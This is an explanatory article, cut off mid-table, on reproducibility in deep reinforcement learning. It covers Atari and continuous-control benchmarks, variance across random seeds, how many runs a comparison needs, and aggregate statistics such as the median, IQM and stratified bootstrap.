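# Reproducibility and benchmark choice in deep reinforcement learning

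## What deep reinforcement learning is and how its results are reported

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Deep reinforcement learning does this using neural networks with many layers. The field took its present shape between 2013 and 2015, when researchers at DeepMind trained networks to play Atari 2600 console games from the pixels on the screen. For most of the time since, researchers in the field have reported progress as scores on video games and simulated robots.

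A typical paper proposes a change to a learning algorithm, shows that the change raises the score, and concludes that the new algorithm is better. That conclusion depends on whether another team following the same recipe would see the same gain (reproducibility) and whether the gain would hold on tasks not used in the paper (benchmark choice).

### Agent, environment, policy and return

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The game is the *environment*, and the program that plays it is the *agent*. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a reward and the next observation. In the usual Atari set-up, the observation is a stack of four recent frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The actions are left, right, fire and do nothing, and the reward comes from the points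 just scored. The console draws 60 frames per second and the agent repeats each action for four frames, so the agent makes 15 decisions per second.

The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action for each observation. The *return* is the total reward from one episode, here one game of Breakout.

During training, most agents aim at a slightly different quantity, the discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

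$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Atari agents commonly use 0.99. At 15 decisions a second, the discount compounds quickly. In Breakout, a brick that the ball will hit in one second counts 86% as much as one hit now, a brick ten seconds away 22%, and a brick thirty seconds away about 1%. An agent can still learn plans whose rewards come late. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes one that learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the Breakout wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and knocked out bricks from the back.

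Results tables, however, contain the undiscounted score, which is not the objective most agents optimise, as Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. Atari agents usually also train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so a seven-point brick from the top rows is worth no more to the agent than a one-point brick from the bottom, even though the published score counts all seven points.

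### The algorithms

Six algorithms come up again and again in arguments about reproducibility. Two of them grew up on Atari.

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is the one that started the field. Mnih and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2015. Its network estimates, for each possible action, the discounted return that will follow, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, with an occasional random move so that it keeps exploring. Training nudges each estimate towards a target:

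$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1}, a)$$

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as estimated by the network. Training a network on its own estimates is unstable. To reduce this instability, DQN draws its training examples at random from a memory of the last million steps and computes the target with an older copy of the network that it updates only periodically.

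*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) added six later improvements to DQN at once. Each had raised scores on its own, but nobody knew which gains would add up. The researchers then removed each improvement in turn, keeping the other five. Removing prioritised replay (revisiting surprising experiences more often) or multi-step targets (looking several rewards ahead before relying on an estimate) lowered the median score a lot. Removing the "dueling" network design made no significant difference to the median, and removing double Q-learning, a correction for overoptimistic estimates, made little. Both had looked like clear gains when added to plain DQN, so the size of a gain depends on what else is in the agent.

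The other four algorithms are used mainly on simulated robots, where an action is a set of continuous quantities such as joint torques rather than one of a few buttons. TRPO, from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update can move it, because one bad update can ruin a working policy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has the same goal but uses a simpler calculation that removes the incentive for large changes. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) adapts DQN to continuous actions, using one network to output a single exact action and another to estimate how good that action is. SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from stored experience, but gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, which makes it explore.

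### The benchmarks

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced the software behind the Atari benchmark. The software, known as ALE, wraps an emulator of the console and gives learning programs access to hundreds of games. Its stated purpose was to evaluate "general, domain-independent AI technology", and playing Atari well was only a means to that end. According to *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024), the original case for using these games was that they vary a lot, pose problems like those an agent might meet in practice, and were designed for people to enjoy, so no researcher could have shaped them to favour an algorithm.

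"General" has a narrow meaning here, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes the goal as a single algorithm that learns each game separately, with fixed hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). A network trained on Breakout cannot play Pong, so only the learning procedure may generalise across games.

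Most papers that use the full benchmark now test on 57 or 60 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) documented that test settings varied between papers. DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves to get the first reward. By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the human reference score on all 57 games. Castro reports a general sense that the benchmark is saturated, but argues that it is still useful for studying how algorithms work.

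The continuous control tasks come mostly from the DeepMind Control Suite and from the tasks in OpenAI's Gym library that run on the physics simulator MuJoCo. A simulated body has to run, hop, swim or balance, and the reward typically measures something like forward speed. These tasks differ from Atari games. Farebrother and Castro note that the motion is relatively smooth, and they found that a larger share of rewards is zero in Atari than in most of the Control Suite tasks they compared. They also note that researchers who work on descendants of DQN test mainly on Atari, while those who work on methods that adjust a policy directly tend to test on robots. Much of the literature therefore never compares the two families of methods on the same tasks.

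StarCraft II is a commercial strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, on a map they can only partly see. DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, released an interface for learning agents in 2017. Because the game has an opponent, researchers report an agent's win rate or its rank on the ladder where humans play, and the scoring method described below does not apply.

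### From training runs to a results table

A *run* is one complete training of an agent from scratch. Many parts of a run are random, including the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory moves. A *random seed*, the number that starts the random number generators, determines how these turn out. Researchers normally train the same algorithm several times with different seeds. Van Hasselt and colleagues used six for their learning curves, and Farebrother and Castro used five.

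A learning curve plots the score against the amount of training. For theirs, Hessel and colleagues paused learning after every million steps, let the current agent play for 500,000 frames, and recorded its average score. After training, they retested the best snapshot, which may not be the last one, and put that result in the table. Error bars can measure different things. In the chart that Kumaran and Hassabis reproduce from the *Nature* paper, the bars show the spread over 30 evaluation episodes, which is how much the score changes from one game to the next. They don't show how much a newly trained agent's score would differ.

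Raw scores cannot be averaged across games, because a good score is around 20 in Pong and in the hundreds of thousands in Atlantis. Researchers therefore rescale each one so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists the usual reference scores for Breakout, which are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. An agent that scores 400 has a human-normalized score of (400 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 13.8, which many papers would report as 1,383%. This means the agent's lead over random play is about 13.8 times the human's lead.

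Van Hasselt and colleagues took an older human score for Breakout, 31.8, from the *Nature* paper. Using it would lower the same agent's score to 13.2. The convention is now 30.5, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses. The "human" in these scores is a professional games tester, a baseline that later critics have disputed.

Here is what the formula does to DQN's scores on five games, with the raw scores from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*:

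| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 385.5 | 13.3 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 1.14 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 1,692.3 | 1.02 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 5,860.6 | 0.14 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 4,753.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The last step is to combine the scores from all the games into one number. Over the full 57 games, DQN's mean human-normalized score is 228%, more than twice the human level, but its median is 79%, which is below it. Three games (Atlantis, Breakout and Video Pinball) account for almost a third of that mean. Hessel and colleagues preferred the median for this reason, and their headline result is a median of 223% for Rainbow against 79% for DQN.

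The table behind that headline combines figures from several sources. The figures for four of the rival algorithms come from their own papers. Two more come from Hessel and colleagues' own implementations, the programs they wrote to run the algorithms. DQN's come from the dueling paper, because the original DQN results did not cover all 57 games. The table gives one median per algorithm under each test condition, with no margin of error.

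Two training lengths are standard on Atari. The longer one, which dates from DQN, is 200 million frames (50 million agent steps), or a little over 38 days of non-stop play at 60 frames per second. (Castro mistakenly prints "around 38 hours".) The shorter one, Atari 100k, tests sample efficiency, which is how well an agent does with a given amount of experience. It allows 100,000 agent steps (400,000 frames) on each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play per game.

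The long version takes so much computing time that researchers economise on runs. A full Rainbow run took about ten days on one graphics processor in 2017. At that rate, five runs on each of 57 games would take a single processor 2,850 days, or nearly eight years, to produce one row of a table. In 2024, Farebrother and Castro still needed five to seven days for each long run, compared with one to two hours for a run of Atari 100k.

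### From a score to a general claim

Suppose a paper announces that a new algorithm beats Rainbow on Atari. Readers can take this to mean any of five things, each of which asks for more evidence than the one before:

1. This run scored well. One agent, trained from one seed, collected a high return.
2. The algorithm scores well. Fresh runs with other seeds, and other people's implementations, would land in about the same place.
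3. The algorithm beats its rival. The gap is larger than chance would produce, and it does not come from better tuning, different code or easier game settings.
4. The algorithm beats its rival on other tasks too, including tasks that nobody had in mind while designing it.
5. The algorithm is useful in the world, outside games and simulators.

A results table documents the first claim and gives some evidence for the next two. The last two are usually why the work is interesting. Castro observes that papers compare algorithms on a standard benchmark and imply that the stronger one would also do better on other problems. Castro also observes that most researchers in the field are not trying to build superhuman video game players.

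People mean different things when they say that a result "transfers". *Policy transfer* means that a trained agent still works when its environment changes, as when the same network plays Breakout with a slightly different paddle and no new training. *Ranking transfer* means that the better of two algorithms on one set of tasks is also better on another, after researchers train both from scratch. *Method transfer* is looser and means that an algorithm or idea developed on a benchmark proves useful elsewhere after retraining and tuning.

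A reinforcement learning method can transfer to a new task even when a policy trained with it cannot. DDPG learned to control simulated robots using DQN's replay memory and slowly refreshed second network. The network DQN trained on Breakout could not control those robots, because it can only choose among four joystick actions.

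## How much identical training runs differ

Researchers can train the same algorithm twice on the same task, with the same code and settings but different random seeds, and get one agent that works and one that has learned almost nothing. A reader who sees only one good run therefore can't tell whether the algorithm is good or the seed was lucky.

### How a small difference grows

When DQN learns Breakout, the seed sets the network's initial weights and the agent's early moves, nearly all of which are random. Suppose that in one run those moves happen to send the ball into the left-hand bricks a few times. The agent stores these rewards in its replay memory, and training on them raises the network's estimates for moves that keep the paddle on the left. The agent then plays more on the left and fills its memory with that play, which the next round of training uses. With another seed, the early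 rewards might come from different bricks. After a few million steps, the two agents have learned from largely different data because each collected its own.

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) calls this the "cascading effect". DQN has a further weakness because it trains on its own estimates, so an early error can affect the targets for later training.

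Supervised learning on a fixed dataset has no such loop. A network that learns to label photographs also starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order, but a bad start doesn't change which photographs are in the dataset. Its accuracy usually varies much less between runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 94.42%, with some pairs of seeds more than one percentage point apart. On the much larger ImageNet, Picard (2021) found a standard deviation of 0.1% over 50 seeds, as cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).

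Much of the variation between identical CIFAR-10 training runs is luck with particular test images. When the CIFAR-10 study split the test set in half, networks that did well on one half did no better than average on the other. By contrast, a reinforcement learning agent from a failed training run usually performs badly however long it is tested.

Supervised learning is not always this steady. The 2026 robustness study trained image classifiers with ten seeds and measured how often a proof could guarantee that small changes to an image would leave the label unchanged. The standard deviation across seeds was 28.8%. A fixed dataset removes one thing that amplifies random differences between runs, but results can still vary a lot if the measure is sensitive enough.

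Offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience instead of collecting its own, is an in-between case. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) tested four such algorithms on four simulated robot tasks and called the variance across seeds small. The average variance it reports for each task corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points in the success rate. This fits the idea that chance differences between runs grow because the agent collects its own data, but only loosely, since nobody ran the same tasks both ways.

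Chance events early in training can also do lasting damage to the network itself. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that training an agent too heavily on its first experiences can ruin the rest of its learning. The data such an agent collected later were good enough to learn from, but it could no longer learn from them. The original explanation was overfitting to early data. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later work has moved towards causes that researchers can measure inside the network, such as "dead" neurons that no longer respond to any input.

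Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested whether a run's starting point determines its score. On five simulated robot tasks, they trained pairs of runs that shared the same initial weights and first batch of experience but differed by chance after that. The scores within a pair had almost no correlation. At least for this agent, chance events later in training outweighed any effect of the starting point.

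### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made the problem widely known with a simple experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo task in which a flat, two-legged body has to run forward, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages were far apart, and a t-test averaged over the whole of training gave t = −9.0916 and p = 0.0016, well below the usual threshold for significance.

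If someone had labelled one group "TRPO" and the other "our improved TRPO", the result would have looked like a solid gain. Five runs was normal at the time, and Henderson and colleagues cite papers that used fewer or reported only the best of several.

The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the published chart shows one of them. The p-value comes from averaging t-tests along the learning curve, which is not a standard test, so it is better read as a sign of a large gap than as an exact probability.

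Chance also affects an agent's scores after training. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms (PPO and two relatives, A2C and ACKTR) with ten seeds each on five Atari games. Each of the 150 trained agents played its game 100 times. In some cases, most of the variation in scores was from one play to the next, and little was due to the seeds. On Seaquest, the ten ACKTR agents had similar distributions of scores, so someone who sampled only a few plays from each might have wrongly concluded that some seeds had produced better agents than others.

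On Q*bert, the scores of individual A2C agents had two peaks. The mean, 2,425, fell between them and was one of the least likely scores. PPO's mean on Breakout was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. The standard error is small because it was calculated from a thousand games, and it implies a standard deviation of about 100 points. The scores covered nearly the whole range available in the game's first level.

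### A hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Ten seeds can show that results vary between runs, but they are too few to show how the results are distributed. For *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 continuous control tasks, 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite and 11 from the MuJoCo set, for a total of 11,800 runs. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million. They scored each run by its average return over all its training episodes, including the early ones, so a run that learns late scores low even if it ends well.

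The distribution of the 100 scores varied by algorithm and task. Some distributions were roughly bell-shaped, some had a long tail on one side, and some had two peaks. The Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard test for normality, found a significant departure from a normal distribution in about 68% of cases.

Papers often summarize the spread of their runs with a mean and standard deviation, which suit a bell curve. But on pendulum-swingup, where the agent must swing a pole upright and keep it there, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and those runs fell outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean.

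Suppose, for example, that 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 193 to 927 and excludes every failure. With two tight clusters like these, the band excludes the failures whenever they make up less than half of the runs. The average learning curve is also misleading, because it passes between the clusters and doesn't match any agent's actual progress.

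Tanaka and Mahmood therefore propose a measure based on percentiles, the *min-max IPR-90* (IPR stands for interpercentile range):

$$\text{min-max IPR-90} = \frac{P_{95} - P_{5}}{M - m} \times 100\%$$

Here $P_{95}$ and $P_{5}$ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of the run scores, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest possible scores for the task. The measure gives the width of the middle 90% of runs as a share of the task's scale. Control Suite tasks run from 0 to 1,000, so a value of 30% means that the 95th percentile is 300 points above the 5th. Where the possible extremes are hard to work out, as in the MuJoCo set, $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest scores seen in the study's own experiments. Percentages are therefore not strictly comparable across benchmarks.

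They also ran four other algorithms 100 times per task. TD-MPC learns a model of how its environment behaves and uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and TD-MPC2 is its successor. DQN and Rainbow played five Atari games. For comparison, they trained image classifiers and an object detector by supervised learning. Averaged over tasks, the spreads were:

| Method | Tasks | Steps per run | IPR-90, whole run | IPR-90, end of run |
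|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 Control Suite | 10 million | 29.28% | 33.37% |
| SAC | 21 Control Suite | 1 million | 19.94% | 25.30% |
| TD-MPC2 | 21 Control Suite | 500,000 | 18.17% | 17.45% |
| TD-MPC | 21 Control Suite | 500,000 | 11.98% | 10.54% |
| DQN | 5 Atari | 50 million | 17.39% | 23.63% |
| Rainbow | 5 Atari | 50 million | 14.31% | 20.81% |
| Supervised learning | 3 datasets | – | at most 5% | – |

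The last column covers only the final 100,000 steps of each run, or 500,000 on Atari. The spread is wider in that column for four of the six algorithms, so slow starts in some runs can't fully explain the differences between runs.

The control figures cover only 21 of the 48 Control Suite tasks because Tanaka and Mahmood dropped any task on which at least one of the four algorithms scored under 200 even in its 95th-percentile run. When every run fails, all the scores are near zero and the spread is tiny, which would make a failing algorithm look dependable. TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four, fell below the 200-point threshold on 17 of the 48 tasks. Training lengths differ by up to a factor of 20, so the table describes these particular set-ups and doesn't rank the algorithms under equal conditions.

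The spread between identical runs matters more when the difference between two algorithms is small. Averaged over the five Atari games, Rainbow's 5th-percentile run scored 48.84% of the scale and DQN's 95th-percentile run scored 28.44%, so no plausible draw of seeds would reverse their order. PPO and SAC had median scores of 28.93% and 26.42% over the 48 tasks. That gap is much smaller than the typical spread of either algorithm, so one run of each would be very weak evidence of which is better.

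Seed choice also affects results in supervised learning. Picard was concerned by even a 0.5% spread between the best and worst of 50 seeds, because ImageNet researchers treat a gain of that size as significant.

### Why some runs fail, and what normalisation changes

To find out where the spread comes from, Bjorck and colleagues tested DrQ-v2, an algorithm related to DDPG that learns from camera images. They trained it 40 times on each of the five Control Suite tasks where earlier results had varied most relative to their size. A few runs that failed completely accounted for much of the variation. On the walker task, several runs had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of these never recovered, while the other runs ended with similar scores.

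Experiments ruled out several possible causes of the variation besides the starting weights. Replacing some of a good policy's actions with random ones lowered the score gradually, so the task was not especially sensitive to random actions. Giving the network pretrained image features also did little to reduce the variation.

They traced the problem to the last step of the policy network. The network computes a raw number for each joint and passes it through the tanh function, which squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. If the raw numbers are very large, the agent pushes every joint to its limit, and small changes to the weights barely alter its actions, so training gets almost no signal about which way to adjust them. All of the walker runs seemed to start in this state, and most got out of it, but the failed runs stayed there.

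The most effective single fix was to rescale the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed length, which keeps the network's raw outputs from growing too large. Bjorck and colleagues combined this "penultimate normalisation" with a penalty on large raw outputs and some extra training of the image features. On the walker task, the standard deviation fell from 350 to 6 and the mean rose from 769 to 964. With two further changes, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell to less than a third of the original agent's.

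So a large spread is not inevitable in reinforcement learning, but the same fix does not work for every algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood tested PPO and SAC with penultimate normalisation and LayerNorm, a common method that keeps the signals inside each layer on a steady scale. For PPO, these methods narrowed the spread or raised the scores, and they worked best together. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. They left all other settings at their defaults, so retuning might change the SAC results. Bjorck and colleagues had warned that the right fix probably depends on the algorithm.

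### What fixing the seed does

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult even when its seed is published, and an exact repeat would not show how much results vary between seeds.

Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish reproducibility from *replicability*, which means repeating an experiment exactly and getting the same numbers. To achieve this, they built a version of DQN with a separate seed for each source of randomness and turned on deterministic GPU calculations in PyTorch, a deep learning library. Five runs on Breakout then produced identical learning curves.

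Next they freed one source of chance at a time and trained five agents for 20 million steps in each condition:

| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation, as % of mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Which stored experiences the agent trained on | 132.8 | 6.69% |
| Arithmetic on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12.41% |
| Exploratory moves | 126.9 | 16.85% |
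| Game randomly repeats the previous action | 29.0 | 37.65% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.61% |

The agents in the graphics processor row had the same initial weights and the same random choices, and they played a deterministic game. They differed only in rounding. A computer rounds each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a graphics processor doesn't always add in the same order. After tens of thousands of steps, the differences were large enough to change a move. From then on the agents had different experiences, and the gap between them kept growing.

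Each row is based on five runs, so the order of the rows is less certain than the decimals make it look. When the researchers scored each agent by its best snapshot instead of its last, the figure for stored experiences rose from 6.69% to 21.49%, largely because of one unusually good agent. The row with repeated actions is also hard to compare with the others because the agents trained under that rule scored far lower.

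Rounding can matter even more than it did on Breakout. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained PPO to invest in Taiwanese shares and repeated the training with the same seed on the same machine. The agents' returns ranged from 83 percentage points below a buy-and-hold strategy to 307 points above it. That range was 70% as wide as the range across 100 different seeds. The agent ranks the shares and holds the top 15. Lin, Yeh and Kao suspect, but did not test, that a difference in the last digits can change which shares it holds, and therefore the data for the next update.

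Even deterministic code can produce different results when the hardware or software changes. Nagarajan and colleagues built a deterministic version of DQN that gave identical results each time it ran on the same machine, but its learning curves differed between the two machines they used. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that PyTorch guarantees reproducibility only within one release on one platform. It also reports that DeepSeek has made the whole training system for its V4 language model deterministic.

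Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, connected the learning program directly to the robot simulator Gazebo, replacing the usual messaging software, whose delays vary from run to run. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to hover. Five runs with the same seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint and the same final return, 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 7.05% of the mean.

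The five identical runs contain no more information about PPO than one of them would, and they can't be used to tell whether another seed would do as well. But repeating a run exactly lets a researcher find a bug by replaying the run in which it appeared, or check that a supposedly harmless change to the code doesn't alter the results.

Giving two algorithms the same list of seeds doesn't make for a matched comparison. Henderson and colleagues did this for fairness, and it does no harm, but once two agents act differently, the same random numbers apply to different situations. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation even between runs of the *same* algorithm that started with the same weights and first experiences, and runs of two different algorithms have even less in common.

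## How many runs a comparison needs and how scores are combined

Identical training runs can end with very different scores, so a gap between two algorithms' average scores may be due to luck. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of luck, but a single run can take days, so researchers need to know how many runs are enough.

### False positives and missed effects

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five training runs of the same DDPG program on HalfCheetah as if they were two different algorithms. The first set scored higher on average, and Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally, gave a p-value of 0.031. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two algorithms were equally good, and by convention a result below 0.05 counts as significant. A second test also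 found a difference and estimated it at between 259 and 1,564 points.

A result like this, where the test finds a difference that doesn't exist, is called a *false positive*. At the 5% level, about one in 20 comparisons between equally good algorithms will produce one, so the risk grows with the number of tests. A researcher who tests a useless change separately on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k has a 74% chance (1 − 0.95²⁶) of finding at least one significant difference. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes real gains harder to detect.

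A finding with a p-value of 0.05 can have more than a 5% chance of being wrong, because that chance also depends on how many of the ideas researchers try actually work. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations that put it as high as 26%.

The opposite error is to miss a real difference. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues also compared two versions of DDPG that explore by adding noise, one to its actions and the other to its network's weights. After five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (Welch's test, p = 0.1). They calculated that a test with five runs each would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and that one with ten runs each would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs each, the difference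 was significant.

### Calculating the number of runs

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_a + z_b)^2\, s^2}{d^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per algorithm, $d$ is the true difference between the two average scores, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores across runs, which the formula assumes is the same for both algorithms. The value of $z_a$ depends on the false positive rate and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value of $z_b$ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80% power, which means missing one real difference in five.

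Suppose an algorithm's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a new algorithm is truly 2 points better. Then

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 5^2}{2^2} = 98$$

so the comparison needs about 98 runs of each algorithm. Halving the gain quadruples the number. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, starts from a measured spread of about 5 percentage points and arrives at 16 runs per configuration for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. It also warns that $s$ has to be the spread between separately trained runs, not between games played by one trained agent.

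With five runs of each algorithm and the same spread, the formula gives a smallest detectable gain of about 9 points. A true gain of 2 points would go undetected roughly nine times out of ten. In the remaining cases, the measured gain would be badly exaggerated, because it has to exceed about 6 points to be significant. If researchers run small experiments and publish only the significant results, the published gains will therefore be too large, even if all the researchers are honest.

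### Where the formula fails

The formula treats $s$ as known and assumes that the average scores follow a bell curve. With five runs, researchers have to estimate $s$ from very little data. Using a t-distribution to account for this raises the smallest detectable gain in the example from about 9 points to about 10.

Researchers can make a larger error when they use a small pilot study to plan the real one. Colas and colleagues showed in a simulation that five pilot runs can easily underestimate the spread by 40%. In one of their examples, this would lead a researcher to plan seven runs per algorithm when the comparison needed 17. They recommend using more runs than the calculation gives.

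Colas and colleagues also checked how often the tests give false positives on real scores. They took 42 runs of one version of DDPG, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and tested the groups as if they came from different algorithms, so any significant result was a false positive. With five runs in each group, Welch's test had a false positive rate slightly above the intended 5%, while the bootstrap's was about 10%. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the scores already collected, allowing repeats, and recording how much the average changes. Five scores are often too few to represent the range of scores the algorithm can produce, and Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap on fewer than 20. These error rates come from one algorithm on one task and may differ for others.

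Rare failures are harder to deal with. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN many times on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, and found that about 5% of the runs did very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures. Without a failure, the average is too high and the spread too small, so the error bars are too narrow and centered too high. Here, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average, but even 30 runs have a 21% chance of including no failures.

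More conservative statistical methods assume almost nothing about the shape of the distribution, but they require many more runs. One of them needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm on PuddleWorld, while the bootstrap needed 30.

### Atari 100k with a hundred runs per game

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how much luck affected a set of published comparisons. It covered five algorithms that build on Rainbow and were tested on Atari 100k, where most papers had used three or five runs per game. DER and OTR are Rainbow retuned for short training. The other three are designed to learn more from each image. DrQ trains on slightly shifted copies of the screen, CURL learns to match altered versions of the same image, and SPR learns to predict its own future internal description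 of the game.

They trained each algorithm 100 times on each of the 26 games, and did this twice for DrQ because its code used non-standard exploration settings, for a total of 15,600 runs. They also ran DER another 2,600 times to check their statistical methods. Together, these runs took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of graphics processor time.

They then imitated ordinary small studies by drawing a few of the 100 runs at random and calculating the median human-normalised score across games. They repeated this 100,000 times, and the medians varied a lot. The published medians for CURL, SPR and DrQ were higher than the re-estimated averages, and the one for DER was lower (Agarwal and Castro, 2021, *RLiable*).

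Part of the error was systematic. Luck on individual games does not cancel out in a median as it does in a mean, so a median from a few runs can be too high or too low even on average. For SPR, using five runs instead of 100 raised the expected median by 0.03 on the scale where a human scores 1, while SPR's average advantage over the standard version of DrQ was only 0.08. This bias differed in size and direction between algorithms, so it did not cancel out when they were compared.

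Three rankings looked doubtful after the re-run:

- **OTR and DER.** OTR had the higher published median, but the new runs suggested that DER may be better.
- **CURL and DER.** CURL's paper had reported the best of ten tests during training, while DER's score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, it came out far above CURL's published result. More runs would not have corrected this error.
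- **SPR and DrQ.** With five runs per game, the 95% confidence interval for SPR's advantage over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so five runs could not settle which was better.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the experiment many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. In the Atari 100k data, reliably detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs per game, and a 10% improvement took about 100. Few projects can do that many, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for ways to get more information from three to ten runs.

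### Stratified bootstrap intervals

They recommend publishing a confidence interval with every combined score. Three runs are too few to say much about one game, but three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores. The *stratified bootstrap* uses all of them:

1. For each game separately, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random and allowing repeats. From runs scoring 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the draw might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9.
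2. Combine the drawn scores from all the games into one number, such as the median.
3. Repeat this 50,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

The bootstrap resamples runs separately within each game so that every game keeps its weight. Agarwal and colleagues checked this method against 200 runs of DER and found that its intervals were accurate from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For a single game, the bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs, which roughly matches the advice of Colas and colleagues.

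The confidence interval measures only the random variation between training runs. It is calculated with the 26 games held fixed, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would do on other games. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because their yes-or-no answers are easy to misread. With 5 to 15 runs per game, SPR's lead over DER was not significant, and a reader might have concluded that there was no improvement. With more runs, the lead was significant. Patterson and colleagues also prefer intervals, because an interval shows how large a gain might be. With enough runs, even a difference too small to matter will be significant.

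### The interquartile mean and its rivals

The choice of average affects both the result and the number of runs it takes to pin it down. Take eight human-normalised scores, pooled from several runs on several games: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.1, 1.3 and 12. The mean is 2.0, or twice the human level, though seven of the eight scores are far below that. The median is 0.5. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) drops the lowest quarter of the scores and the highest quarter, here two at each end, and averages the rest:

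$$\text{IQM} = \frac{0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.1}{4} = 0.6$$

Changing a few of the scores shows what each average responds to:

| Scores | Mean | Median | IQM |
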